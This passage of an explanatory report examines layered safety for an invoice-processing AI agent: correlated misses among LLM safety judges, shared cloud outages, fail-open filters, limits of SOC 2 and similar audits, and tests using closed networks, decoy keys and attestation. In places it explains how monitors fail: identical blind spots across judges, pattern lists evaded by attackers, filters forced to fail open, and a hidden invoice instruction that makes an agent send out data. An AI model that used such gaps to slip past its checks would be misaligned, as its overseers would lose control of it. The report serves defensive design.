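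PTC's *Beta Factor Model* calls this the most basic model of its kind. A real common cause might defeat two layers but not the third. The model also doesn't provide a value for β, which has to come from measurement.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make software safer by having several people write the same program separately, running all the versions and taking the majority answer. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities, told not to discuss the work with one another, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

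The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst got more than 99% of the tests right. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, when we would expect about 126 if their failures were independent. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California 936 times, and they failed together on 325 tests, compared with about two expected by chance.

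The students had misunderstood the same things. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot about 180 degrees. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs.

Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs. They concluded that a system built from several versions may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that extra versions are useless. Some supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In a later analysis, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that minor differences in how programmers work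 would do little to prevent shared failures. Separate engineering teams are therefore weak evidence that filters a developer buys from two companies miss different things.

### Do AI models miss the same actions?

Many safety layers are now language models that read each action an agent proposes and allow or block it. There is good evidence that models from different companies make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models, even those from different companies, shared more of their errors.

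Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlated at about 0.77 on average, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Having models vote doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84% of questions right and the best single model got 90.5%, although some of that gap may come from letting weak models vote.

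Judging whether a command is dangerous is very different from answering exam questions or making forecasts. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested this directly with 1,119 agent actions, 560 of which a safety check should have blocked. Two judges built on Anthropic's Claude models each missed 10.5% of the 560. If they had failed independently, both would have missed about 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%. In the beta-factor model, that corresponds to a common share of about 46%. Three layers that each miss 5% of harmful actions, with the same common share, would all miss about 1 harmful action in 43.

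Using a judge from another company hardly helped. The misses of a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek overlapped with those of the OpenAI and Anthropic judges about as much as the Anthropic judges' misses overlapped with one another. Yang's data can't show whether the models have the same weaknesses or some actions are hard to judge.

Pairing one Claude judge with a list of 174 text patterns, which uses no AI model, worked much better. The patterns alone missed 13.4% of the harmful actions, but the pair missed only 1.3%, close to the rate expected if their misses were independent. This doesn't prove independence, and on risky commands collected by another team, the patterns' misses overlapped more with the judges'. Nobody was trying to evade the checks, either, and an attacker who knows the patterns can write a command that matches none of them.

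Even a layer that fails for different reasons adds safety only if it catches harmful actions that the other layers miss. The patterns missed 53% of harmful actions on tasks they didn't cover, such as cloud administration. Yang then added patterns for cloud systems, which cut the list's overall misses by 20%. But every set of three AI judges had already caught the additional actions, so the new patterns didn't improve the combined result. The invoice firm therefore can't tell from a vendor's advertised catch rate how much the product would add to its existing checks.

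### What separate providers share

Layers can also fail together when their providers depend on the same supplier. Two sandbox companies may rent from one cloud, or both run Firecracker on Linux and share any flaw in Linux's virtualization code. A monitor may use the same model as the agent it watches. A firm that connects three filters through one gateway, such as LiteLLM, depends on that gateway for all of them. AI companies can also share a contractor, and in one case a testing firm's open network let out models from four of them.

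One of the biggest shared dependencies, Amazon's DynamoDB database, became unreachable late on 19 October 2025 because of a fault in Amazon's Northern Virginia data centres. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that three copies of a program kept the database's address records up to date, so that losing one copy would not stop the updates. The outage came from an interaction between two of these copies. One ran late and overwrote new records with old ones. The other then deleted the old records as out of date, which left the database with no address.

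Many other Amazon services use that database. Over the next fourteen and a half hours, customers had trouble starting virtual machines and containers, getting temporary credentials and signing in. SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) reports that users also lost access to ChatGPT and Perplexity.

Virtual machines that were already running kept working. If a firm starts a new sandbox for every invoice and its sandbox company rented from that region, the quickest way to keep working would have been to reuse an old sandbox. Invoices from different suppliers would then no longer have been kept separate.

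A month later, on 18 November, Cloudflare's network failed for about three hours, and some services took longer to recover. Cloudflare (2025) traced the failure to a change in database permissions, which put duplicate entries into a file that its bot detector uses. The file grew past a fixed limit, and the software that routes traffic crashed when it read the file. Websites that rely on Cloudflare showed visitors an error page. If one of the invoice firm's suppliers used Cloudflare, a second hosted browser company would not have helped, because its browser would have received the same error page. ThousandEyes notes that Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December.

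### When a safety check is unreachable

When a check can't run, it fails closed if actions stop and fails open if they go ahead without it. Cloudflare's services did both during the November outage. Access, which controls who can log in to a company's applications, failed closed, so most new logins failed and nobody got in unchecked. The email filter kept delivering messages, but with weaker spam detection. On Cloudflare's older software, the bot detector scored every visitor as a bot, so websites that block bots also blocked real people.

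Safety filters for AI models also differ in what happens when they fail. If Microsoft's content filter is down or too slow, the request completes unfiltered, and the only sign is an error message inside the response. LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* describes an outside filter that lets requests through by default if it hasn't responded after 30 seconds. LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS* describes a competing filter for the same gateway that blocks requests by default when it is unavailable. By default, a product from the monitoring company Fiddler blocks requests if its service is unreachable but lets them through if one of its internal checks doesn't finish.

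When layers fail open, a single outage can disable several of them at once. Suppose the three independent layers run on one cloud that is down 0.1% of the time, about nine hours a year, and all of them fail open while the agent keeps working. Harmful actions would then get through about 1 time in 890 instead of 1 in 8,000. An attacker might also be able to make a filter fail open without an outage, by using a very long document to push it past its time limit. If the agent runs on the same cloud as its checks, it stops when they do, which makes sharing a cloud safer than it looks.

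Failing closed, or stopping the agent whenever a provider is down, protects the firm but interrupts its work. An agent that needs five providers, each down 0.1% of the time at different moments, would be idle for about 44 hours a year, compared with about nine hours if it needed only one. People also look for ways around a blocked system. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for companies to ask after the Cloudflare outage, including who approved emergency routing changes and whether temporary workarounds had become permanent.

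Failing closed would do the invoice firm little harm, since a draft payment can usually wait a day. The firm should plan for employees to process urgent invoices by hand, so that during an outage nobody has to choose between paying a supplier and switching off a check.

Neither fail-open nor fail-closed settings cover every failure. Amazon had designed its customer support site to skip an account check if the check failed. During the October outage, the check returned wrong answers instead of failing, so the site locked out legitimate customers. A setting also has no effect where the check never runs. API7, which makes a gateway for AI models, warns that its filters let uploaded files, such as a PDF invoice, through unscreened, even if the customer has set the filters to fail closed. It also warns that its logs don't record that the files were unscreened.

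### What diversity costs

Each extra provider adds a layer that a harmful action has to get past, but if it holds the firm's invoices, it also adds a company that a thief could break into to steal them. The Gray Swan filter, for example, needs its own API key and can receive both the model's inputs and outputs. If each provider had a 1% chance a year of a breach that exposed the invoices, the yearly chance of at least one breach would be about 3% with three independent providers and about 6% with six.

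Adding providers also creates more chances for their assumptions to conflict. Four providers form six pairs and a fifth adds four more, although many pairs never interact. Knight and Leveson point out that even in hardware, redundancy can make a system less reliable because it adds components that can fail.

An extra layer is most useful if it fails for different reasons than the existing layers and needs little new access. By that standard, the invoice firm's best options don't involve another provider.

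| Possible extra layer | Likely to fail when the agent's model does? | Gives another company access to invoices? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI judge from a second company | Often | Yes |
| An employee who reads only the agent's summary | Often, because a misled model may write a misleading summary | No |
| Code that compares the bank account with the firm's records | Rarely, but it catches only changed accounts | No |
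| A phone call to the supplier, using a number from the firm's records | Rarely | No |

A second sandbox company is worth considering as a standby for outages if it doesn't rent from the same cloud. It would not catch harmful actions that the first one misses. The firm would have to set and test the standby's network rules in advance, because a programmer who switches providers during an outage could easily move the invoices into a sandbox with open internet access.

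## What does a vendor's security certification attest?

A small firm can't inspect its sandbox provider's machines, so it has to rely on someone else's inspection. When customers ask about security, sandbox and browser service providers usually offer a certificate or an audit report, most often a SOC 2 report. These documents are useful, but they cover less than many customers assume, and few require anyone to test an agent by attacking it.

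### What is in a SOC 2 report?

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on one company's controls, the procedures and settings it uses to prevent or detect problems. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for SOC (System and Organization Controls) reports, and only a licensed accounting firm may sign one. Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, stresses in *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026) that SOC 2 "is not a certification".

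AICPA's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) lists three parts of a report:

- a description of the system, which the company's management writes
- a written statement by management that the description is accurate and the controls work
- the auditor's opinion on both, with a list of the tests and their results

Management therefore decides much of what the auditor examines. It chooses which services to include, which controls to list, and which of five categories to cover (security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy). As a result, two companies with SOC 2 reports may have had quite different examinations.

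The AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) provides general criteria for each category, used to judge whether a company's controls give reasonable assurance of achieving its own objectives. For example, one confidentiality criterion requires a company to dispose of confidential information. The *SOC 2 Report* (2025) of OneTrust, a privacy software company, lists four controls for this criterion. One is to delete a customer's confidential data when the customer's service ends, and the auditor checked the paperwork for a sample of closed accounts. A sandbox company could list the same control, and its auditor might never look at what happens to a virtual machine after a five-minute session.

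Linford & Co, an audit firm, explains that a Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually 12 months. A company that wrote a good rule last week could pass a Type I examination without ever having followed it.

### How auditors test controls

*Type 2 SOC 2* (2025), from the British hosting company ANS, describes the four methods its auditor used. The auditor asked staff questions, watched them work, inspected documents and settings, and repeated some of the company's own checks. None of these methods involves trying to break in. A company may hire penetration testers as one of its controls, but the SOC 2 auditor would normally only read their report.

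Pawlicki says a SOC 2 examination gives the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. That level describes how thoroughly the auditor must examine the controls that management listed, and it doesn't cover any control that management left out.

Auditors also work from samples. OneTrust's auditor checked 25 new employees and found that one had not completed security training, a failure auditors call an exception. OneTrust still received a clean opinion, because an auditor qualifies the opinion only if the problems are serious enough to affect the conclusion.

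An auditor's sample can show no exceptions even if the company sometimes skipped a control. If the company skipped it 5% of the time, 25 random checks would still have a 0.95^25, or about 28%, chance of finding no exceptions. Auditors may examine even less evidence for automatic controls. For example, to test a tool that warns OneTrust's administrators when sensitive data may be leaving, the auditor inspected the tool's settings and one example alert.

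### Suppliers and customers outside the audit

A company that rents its computers from a cloud provider can treat the provider in two ways in its SOC report. Under the inclusive method, the auditor also examines the provider's relevant controls. Under the carve-out method, the company leaves the provider's services out of the examination and lists the kinds of controls it expects the provider to have (Schneider Downs, *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*). Companies rarely use the inclusive method (Lorraine, *Complementary Subservice Organization Controls*).

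ANS and OneTrust both excluded Microsoft's Azure cloud from the scope of their audits. ANS's report lists five controls that ANS expects Azure to have, all for physical security at data centres, such as guards and card readers. A sandbox company that copied this list would omit what its customers most need from the cloud, which is keeping one customer's rented machine separate from another's.

A company can also assume that its customers will carry out certain controls. *Complementary User Entity Controls in SOC 2 Reports* quotes the AICPA's definition, which says these controls are necessary for the company to meet its commitments. ANS lists seven, including supervising how the customer's own staff use the service and reporting compromised accounts immediately. Its auditor did not check whether any customer carried out these controls.

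Both exclusions make the auditor's opinion conditional. ANS's auditor concluded that the company's controls worked if Azure and the customers also applied the controls that ANS had assumed. This is an assume-guarantee statement, so it remains true even if a customer has applied none of those controls.

### An invented report, line by line

Suppose the invoice firm is considering Larchbox, an invented sandbox company, and asks for its SOC 2 report in December 2026. The lines below are much shorter than those in a real report but follow the same pattern.

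> System: Larchbox Sandboxes, US East region. Period: 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026.

The first part is the system boundary. If the firm uses Larchbox's European region or its new hosted browser, the report doesn't cover what the firm is buying. The report also doesn't cover October and November 2026, so a flaw Larchbox introduced in October would not appear in it.

> Category: security.

The auditor gave no opinion on availability or confidentiality. The criterion about disposing of confidential information falls under confidentiality, so the auditor did not have to check whether Larchbox destroys old sandboxes as it promises. The firm can ask Larchbox why it left confidentiality out.

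> Larchbox rents its machines from a cloud company. We did not examine that company's controls.

Because of this carve-out, the firm needs the cloud company's own report to learn more, and it may be unable to get that report if it isn't a customer of that cloud. It can ask Larchbox whether anyone there has read the report, since ANS lists reading Azure's report as one of the ways it monitors Azure.

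> Control: each sandbox runs in its own microVM. Test: inspected system settings. No exceptions noted.

The auditor saw that Larchbox had configured separate microVMs, which is better evidence than a claim on a website. But the auditor did not try to escape from one, and the underlying software can have an undiscovered flaw even when the configuration is correct.

> Control: engineers install critical security updates on host machines within 14 days. Test: inspected 25 updates. One took 31 days.

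This may be the most useful line in the report, because customers normally can't see whether a provider updates its host machines, and here an outside auditor has checked. The exception also matters more than OneTrust's missed training, because a late Linux update could expose every customer on a machine. The firm should ask which update was late and read Larchbox's explanation. Management writes these explanations, though, and in both real reports they appear in a part that the auditor did not examine.

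> Control: the firewall enforces the network rules that each customer sets. Test: inspected firewall settings and one blocked connection. No exceptions noted.

The firewall enforces only the rules a customer sets. If the customer sets none, the control still works as designed, even though the sandbox can reach the whole internet.

> Customers are responsible for restricting outbound traffic from their sandboxes.

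Under this sentence, which is probably near the end of a long list, the invoice firm is responsible for closing the network. The auditor assumed that customers do this.

> In our opinion, in all material respects, the controls operated effectively, if the cloud company and customers applied the controls assumed in their design.

Larchbox has a clean SOC 2 opinion. Suppose the firm's programmer sees the badge, assumes that the network is closed and keeps the default settings. A hidden instruction in an invoice then leads the agent to write code that sends the firm's records to a stranger. The whole SOC 2 report is still correct, because the microVM holds and the firewall works, but the data leaves because the firm has set no firewall rules.

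A report of this kind is also unlikely to reveal a mismatch like the open name lookups in AgentCore's Sandbox mode. To find it, the auditor would have to test that particular promise and think of name lookups as a way out of the sandbox.

### ISO 27001 and ISO 42001

ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, requires an organisation to assess its risks, choose controls, assign responsibility for them and review whether they work. The 2022 version includes a reference list of 93 controls, and the organisation must explain which ones it uses and which it leaves out. But a customer may see only a certificate with a short statement of scope. A SOC 2 report gives customers more to examine because it includes individual tests and exceptions.

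ISO 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same approach to AI. It requires an organisation to assess its AI systems' risks and possible effects on people. The certificate covers the management system, so it doesn't attest that a particular model resists prompt injection. Anthropic announced an ISO 42001 certificate in January 2025, a year before its models' first break-in during tests at Irregular. Having a process for finding risks didn't ensure that anyone would check whether the testing firm's network was closed.

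For both standards, a certification body first reviews the organisation's documents and then checks whether staff follow them. It returns at least once a year and repeats the full audit every three years.

### FedRAMP

FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services that federal agencies use. An independent assessor tests the service against a long list of government security controls, and a government official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. With a SOC 2 report, each customer makes that decision.

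FedRAMP's traditional process includes penetration testing. Under its guidance, testers try to get from one customer's environment into another's. A customer of a hosted sandbox can't test that boundary. The provider then has to scan for flaws every month and be reassessed every year. FedRAMP 20x, a route introduced in 2025, replaces much of the paperwork with automated evidence.

For the invoice firm, a FedRAMP authorisation would be better evidence of isolation than an ISO certificate. The firm would still have to check that it was buying the authorised version, because providers often run a separate version for government. The assessor tests the cloud service but not any agent that a customer later builds on it.

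### AIUC-1 and STAR for AI

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, in 2025. The standard covers security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and harm to society. An auditor reviews the company's controls, and testers attack the agent itself, for example with prompt injection and attempts to extract data. This testing must be repeated at least every three months, which suits products whose underlying models change often.

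The company behind AIUC-1 also arranges insurance for agents. This gives it a reason to want accurate tests, because claims on certified agents are expensive. But it also needs companies to seek certification, and they may prefer a standard they can pass. The scheme is too new for anyone to know which incentive is stronger.

AIUC-1 best suits a finished product, such as a customer service agent. The invoice firm would learn little from it about an E2B sandbox, and a test of another agent that uses E2B would not cover the firm's own prompts, tools and permissions.

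The Cloud Security Alliance, which wrote Agent 3SRM, launched STAR for AI in October 2025. At Level 1, a company answers a questionnaire about its AI controls and posts the answers in a public registry. Nobody outside the company has to verify them. Level 2 adds an ISO 42001 certificate and an automated review of the answers. The registry's main advantage is that anyone can read it, whereas a SOC 2 report is restricted to customers, prospective customers and others who know enough about the service.

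| Scheme | Who examines | What they examine | How often | Do testers attack the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | Licensed accounting firm | Controls that management listed, against AICPA criteria | Usually every year | No |
| ISO 27001 | Certification body | How the organisation manages security risks | Yearly visits; full audit every three years | No |
| ISO 42001 | Certification body | How the organisation manages AI risks | Yearly visits; full audit every three years | No |
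| FedRAMP (traditional route) | Independent assessor, then a government official | A cloud service, against government controls | Yearly, with monthly scans | They attack the cloud service, but not a customer's agent |
| AIUC-1 | Auditor and technical testers | An AI agent and the controls around it | Yearly certificate; tests at least every three months | Yes |
| STAR for AI, Level 1 | The company itself | Its own answers about AI controls | Yearly update | No |
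| STAR for AI, Level 2 | Certification body, plus automated review | AI management system and questionnaire answers | Follows the ISO 42001 cycle | No |

A company can combine some of these. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Illustrative Type 2 SOC 2® Report* (2023) gives an example in which the auditor also tests the company against the alliance's own list of cloud controls. A large bank could ask a sandbox company for an extra test like this, for instance on default network settings, but the invoice firm probably couldn't.

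### Are certified companies safer?

A study of whether certified companies have fewer breaches needs to compare them with similar companies that aren't certified. Counting breaches at certified companies alone isn't enough, and uncertified large cloud companies are hard to find because nearly all of them have certificates.

Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011) compared websites that had a privacy seal from TRUSTe with websites that didn't. It used data from SiteAdvisor, a service that automatically tested sites by checking their downloads for spyware and giving them email addresses to see how much junk mail arrived. About 5.4% of the sites with a seal were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of other sites. The difference remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites.

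Edelman's explanation was adverse selection. A seal helps most on sites that visitors would otherwise distrust, so if it is easy to get, untrustworthy sites have the most reason to apply. Sites with a seal from BBBOnline, a stricter scheme, were slightly more trustworthy than average. In 2014 TRUSTe settled a Federal Trade Commission complaint that it had skipped more than 1,000 promised yearly reviews.

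These results don't transfer directly to SOC 2. The data came from 2006, the seals concerned privacy, and a SOC 2 report takes far more work than TRUSTe required. About 95% of the sites TRUSTe certified were trustworthy. But the same mechanism could apply wherever customers look for a badge without asking how hard it was to get.

Juhee Kwon and M. Eric Johnson studied breaches more directly in *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (2018). American hospitals could receive government money by attesting that they had met standards for electronic health records, which included a security risk analysis. Kwon and Johnson matched hospitals that attested with similar ones that hadn't, then compared how their breaches changed over time. Hospitals that attested had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but no further improvement the next year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose at first and later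 fell. Kwon and Johnson found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by staff.

This is better evidence than a simple comparison, and it suggests that attestation can help. But the hospitals attested for themselves and were adopting new record systems at the same time, so the study can't isolate the effect of an outside audit. Neither study involved AI agents, and a sandbox company's certificate could easily have a larger or smaller effect.

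### The allegations against Delve

Companies often prepare for SOC 2 with software that collects evidence from their systems, which can save an auditor from sorting through dozens of screenshots. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026) reports that some of these software companies promised results within weeks or even hours, and referred customers to small accounting firms that signed large numbers of reports. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman complained that some firms' reports were identical except for the client's logo. Schellman competes with those cheaper firms, so O'Brien has an interest in criticising them.

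In March 2026 an anonymous writer, DeepDelver, accused one such software company, Delve, of hosting web pages that listed security measures its customers had never put in place. DeepDelver's *Delve* included a leaked spreadsheet and reports. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises further claims that Delve produced audit conclusions before the period under examination had ended and marked controls as effective without evidence. If the allegations are true, hundreds of companies may have reports that don't reflect any real testing.

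Delve denied the allegations. It said independent auditors, not Delve, issue the final opinions, and that what the writer called pre-filled evidence was only standard templates. On 3 April its founders, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, called the posts a smear campaign that mixed invented claims with selected screenshots, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

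The reply about templates is partly convincing, because two honest companies that use the same software may well describe their controls in the same words. Identical test results, or a conclusion written before the audit period ended, would be harder to explain. The reply about independent auditors matters only if the auditors did their own work, which is in dispute.

The commercial consequences came quickly. The start-up investor Y Combinator dropped Delve, though Kocalar called it "parting ways", according to The Tech.

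Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that customers including Lovable and Wispr Flow announced moves to rival companies. The allegations remain unproven, and customers may leave an accused supplier just to protect their own reputations.

LiteLLM, the gateway whose malicious versions reached PyPI in March, also left Delve. TechCrunch's *Popular AI gateway startup LiteLLM ditches controversial startup Delve* reports that LiteLLM planned to get new certifications through another company. The malware and the disputed certificates are separate problems. The attackers got in through an unpinned security scanner, and even an honest auditor could have missed the unpinned scanner if no listed control required pinned versions.

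### How the accounting profession responded

Whether or not the claims about Delve are true, its business depended on an arrangement with auditors that can weaken an audit. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) lists terms in contracts between software companies and auditors that could threaten an auditor's independence. For example, the software company might set the audit's fee and deadline, or supply most of the auditor's clients. An auditor that relies on the company for clients could lose much of its income if it reports too many problems.

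Accounting firms in the AICPA's review programme have another firm check their work every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). Copied work may not be visible in a single SOC 2 audit, so *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026) advises reviewers who see warning signs to compare several audits, often about five. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests would suggest that the auditor hadn't considered each client separately. The AICPA also planned, starting in June 2026, to contact reviewers of firms with SOC 2 clients.

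These checks should catch careless copying, but three years is a long time when a software company can help produce hundreds of reports in a single year. They also cover only accounting firms that take part. Pawlicki points out that some people who sign fraudulent reports may not be licensed. A customer can check whether a firm is licensed with its state's accountancy board.

### What certification is good for

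An honest SOC 2 examination makes a company write down what its system includes, which suppliers it depends on and what its customers must do. Many small companies would otherwise never do this. Staff also know that an auditor will ask for evidence that they followed each control the company has listed. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, says that companies that care about security treat an auditor's findings as a chance to improve.

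A customer's contract can also require the vendor to provide a new Type II report every year, covering the product the customer uses, and the customer can ask for an explanation of each exception. These terms are easier to enforce than a promise of "enterprise-grade security" because they are specific.

The best argument for certification is that small customers have no realistic alternative. The invoice firm would spend $1,800 a year on sandboxes at E2B's minimum of $150 a month. Even if an audit cost only $18,000, it would equal ten years of those fees, and E2B is unlikely to let every small customer send its own auditors. One examination with a report that thousands of customers can read is much cheaper, and a specialist will usually do it better than the firm's only programmer could.

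A customer who gets a report is still responsible for the risk, as the Journal of Accountancy points out. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) advises customers to evaluate a report's scope, testing and findings before relying on its conclusions.

The invoice firm should ask for the full report, since a badge doesn't show the scope, the exceptions or the suppliers the audit left out. If time is short, the programmer should start with the list of controls the customer must run and compare it with the firm's settings. If the list includes outbound traffic, the programmer is responsible for closing the network.

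## How can a developer test a provider's claims?

A customer can test some of a provider's promises by running its own code in the hosted sandbox. Before the agent's code runs, the invoice firm can run a short program there to see which outside machines it can reach. The firm shouldn't test the isolation between customers this way, because trying to break out would probably violate the provider's terms and, if it succeeded, could expose other customers' data. Specialists have to test that isolation, except during events such as Vercel's public challenge.

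### Checking that the network is closed

A single web request would have exposed Irregular's open network but missed the name lookups in AgentCore's Sandbox mode. A good check therefore tries each likely way out: a web page by name, a server by its numeric address, a name lookup, and the package registry the sandbox was using a moment earlier.

The firm should send these requests to a server it owns wherever possible, so it can watch both ends. An error message inside the sandbox may mean that the firewall blocked the request, or that the request got out and only the reply was lost, and the server's log shows which happened. To test name lookups, the firm can buy a domain, run the name server that answers for it, and have each sandbox look up a new random name under that domain. If that name appears in the name server's log, data can leave the sandbox through lookups.

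A misspelled address would also make the check report a closed network. To catch such mistakes, the firm should occasionally run the check in a sandbox that has open internet access and contains no invoice. If the check is working, it should report an open network there.

The firm can repeat the check after the agent's code has finished, in case someone changed the rules in between. A request that reaches the firm's server is still a clear sign of an open route. If no request arrives, that is weaker evidence of a blocked route than it was before the code ran, because planted code may have tampered with the sandbox.

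### Decoy credentials

Decoy credentials, or canary tokens, can sometimes show who reads the firm's data on the provider's own machines, which network tests can't. A decoy is a working key to an empty account. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so any use sets off an alarm.

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the security company Dragos put decoys in about two million prompts to AI services. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the test ran from July to November 2026 and exposed break-ins at three hosting companies, which didn't know until Dragos told them. In the largest break-in, attackers copied every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October and tried some of the decoy keys within hours.

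Some of the stolen requests carried a "zero data retention" setting, which means the provider should not store prompts after answering them. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language article from anoni.net, also describes leaks that didn't involve a break-in. On one resale marketplace, sellers could read and keep customers' prompts by switching on their logs. The AI company MiniMax said its security software had collected web addresses from some zero-retention requests and automatically visited a few of them. An attempt to log in with a decoy key is therefore much stronger evidence of misuse than a visit to a decoy link, which can come from a scanner.

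OpenRouter forwards requests to many model hosts. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that it had removed three hosts and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints. OpenRouter has tested hosts and plans to run similar tests continuously. The report also lists hosts' own notices, including one from Together about prompts that leaked in June and July. Together's endpoints had all passed a statistical test of model identity in 2024, but that test doesn't check whether a host leaks customers' data.

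Suppose a thief copies a random 1% of the invoice firm's prompts and tries every key in them. If 50 prompts a month contain decoys, the chance that the thief copies at least one is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. With 300, it is about 95%. Decoys sent only on the first of the month would miss a theft like the one in late October. A thief who wants invoices rather than keys may never try a decoy key, so the theft could go undetected.

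The firm should give each provider a different decoy, so that an alarm shows where the leak probably happened. Decoys also work in the systems that build software, and the newsletter tl;dr sec lists a free tool by Alessandro Brucato of Tracebit that adds decoy AWS keys to them. A decoy key beside LiteLLM's publishing keys might have warned its developers in the five days between the attack on Trivy and the malicious releases, if the attackers had tried to use it.

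### Comparing logs

The firm's software should count the sandboxes it starts and the requests it sends to the model, then compare its totals with the providers' records. If E2B lists a sandbox that the firm never started, someone may have stolen the firm's API key. If the model API charges for far more input than the firm sent, the firm should ask the provider to explain the difference.

Missing entries are harder to interpret. E2B sends signed notices of sandbox lifecycle events and exports logs to Enterprise customers, but it promises only "best-effort delivery", so a missing entry doesn't necessarily mean something is wrong. Comparing records won't reveal an event that the provider failed to notice, such as the three break-ins that Dragos found.

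### A test plan for the invoice agent

| When | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Before each invoice, with only the package registry open | Download the pinned PDF library | The download works and the checksum matches |
| Before each invoice, after closing the network | Request the library again | No reply within five seconds |
| Before each invoice, after closing the network | Contact the firm's own server by name and by numeric address | No reply, and nothing in the server's log |
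| Before each invoice, after closing the network | Look up a new random name | Nothing in the name server's log |
| Before each invoice, after closing the network | List the keys in the sandbox | Only the decoy |
| All the time | Watch for use of any decoy | None |
| Every evening | Compare the firm's counts with the providers' | The same totals |
| Every month | Run the network tests in an open, empty sandbox; use one decoy on purpose | The tests report an open network, and the alarm reaches an employee |

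If a test before an invoice crashes or gives any result other than the expected one, the software destroys the sandbox without copying in the invoice and starts no more sandboxes until the programmer has found the cause. If anyone uses a decoy outside the monthly test, the firm stops the agent and replaces every real key the provider could have seen. A mismatch in the evening's totals needs an explanation the next day, but a single missing entry doesn't stop the work.

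If the sandbox provider cannot block name lookups, this plan will stop the agent on its first day. The owner can then change providers or knowingly accept unblocked lookups.

### How remote attestation works

None of these tests shows what software the provider is running. Remote attestation, which is unrelated to an auditor's attestation, provides evidence of this from the hardware. It requires a processor with a trusted execution environment, which runs a program in encrypted memory that the machine's operator cannot access.

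1. The customer sends the machine a random number.
2. The hardware calculates a hash, like a package's checksum, of the protected software and its settings as they load. This is the measurement.
3. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement, the customer's number and a public encryption key. The secret signing key is supposed to stay inside the hardware.
4. The customer checks the report.
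5. If the report passes, the customer encrypts the data so that only the measured software can read it, and sends it.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists the checks in step 4. The signature must lead back to the manufacturer, and the measurement must match a value the customer trusts. The random number must be the one the customer just sent, so that the provider can't replay an old report.

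An attestation report that passes verification is evidence of which software started and on what hardware. But the published measurement is of little use unless someone has examined that software's source code.

A report can also cover an individual answer. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system for proving that an agent's answer passed through a particular safety filter. The software hashes the user's input *x* and the agent's response *r* together, and the hardware signs the result along with the measurement *m*:

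*report = Sign(m, Hash(x, r))*

Changing the filter's code changes *m*, and changing the answer changes the hash. The system detected all 210 simulated attempts to tamper with the code, the answer or the report. But one of the filters recognised only 54% of unsafe content, so an unsafe answer could still come with a valid proof. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise it as proof of safety. The report also did not cover GPT-5.1, which their agent used through an ordinary API.

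For the invoice firm, an attested sandbox would run planted code just as faithfully as honest code.

### Attested services in 2025 and 2026

Most attested model services are still small. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) estimates that hosts offering them carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic. But larger companies are becoming interested. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing such a service, and *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere plans to publish its serving software so that auditors can check it.

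Attackers broke into two attested services that autumn. Miller explains that the breached server at Phala was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI the protection was on, but the measured software included SGLang, the program that serves its models, and NEAR AI had never set a password for SGLang's administrative controls. An attacker reached those controls through a second flaw. NEAR AI acknowledges in its *Security Incident Report* (2026) that the attacker could have watched customers' requests on that server, including those in confidential mode. Outside reviewers had noticed the missing password in August, but not the rest of the attack path.

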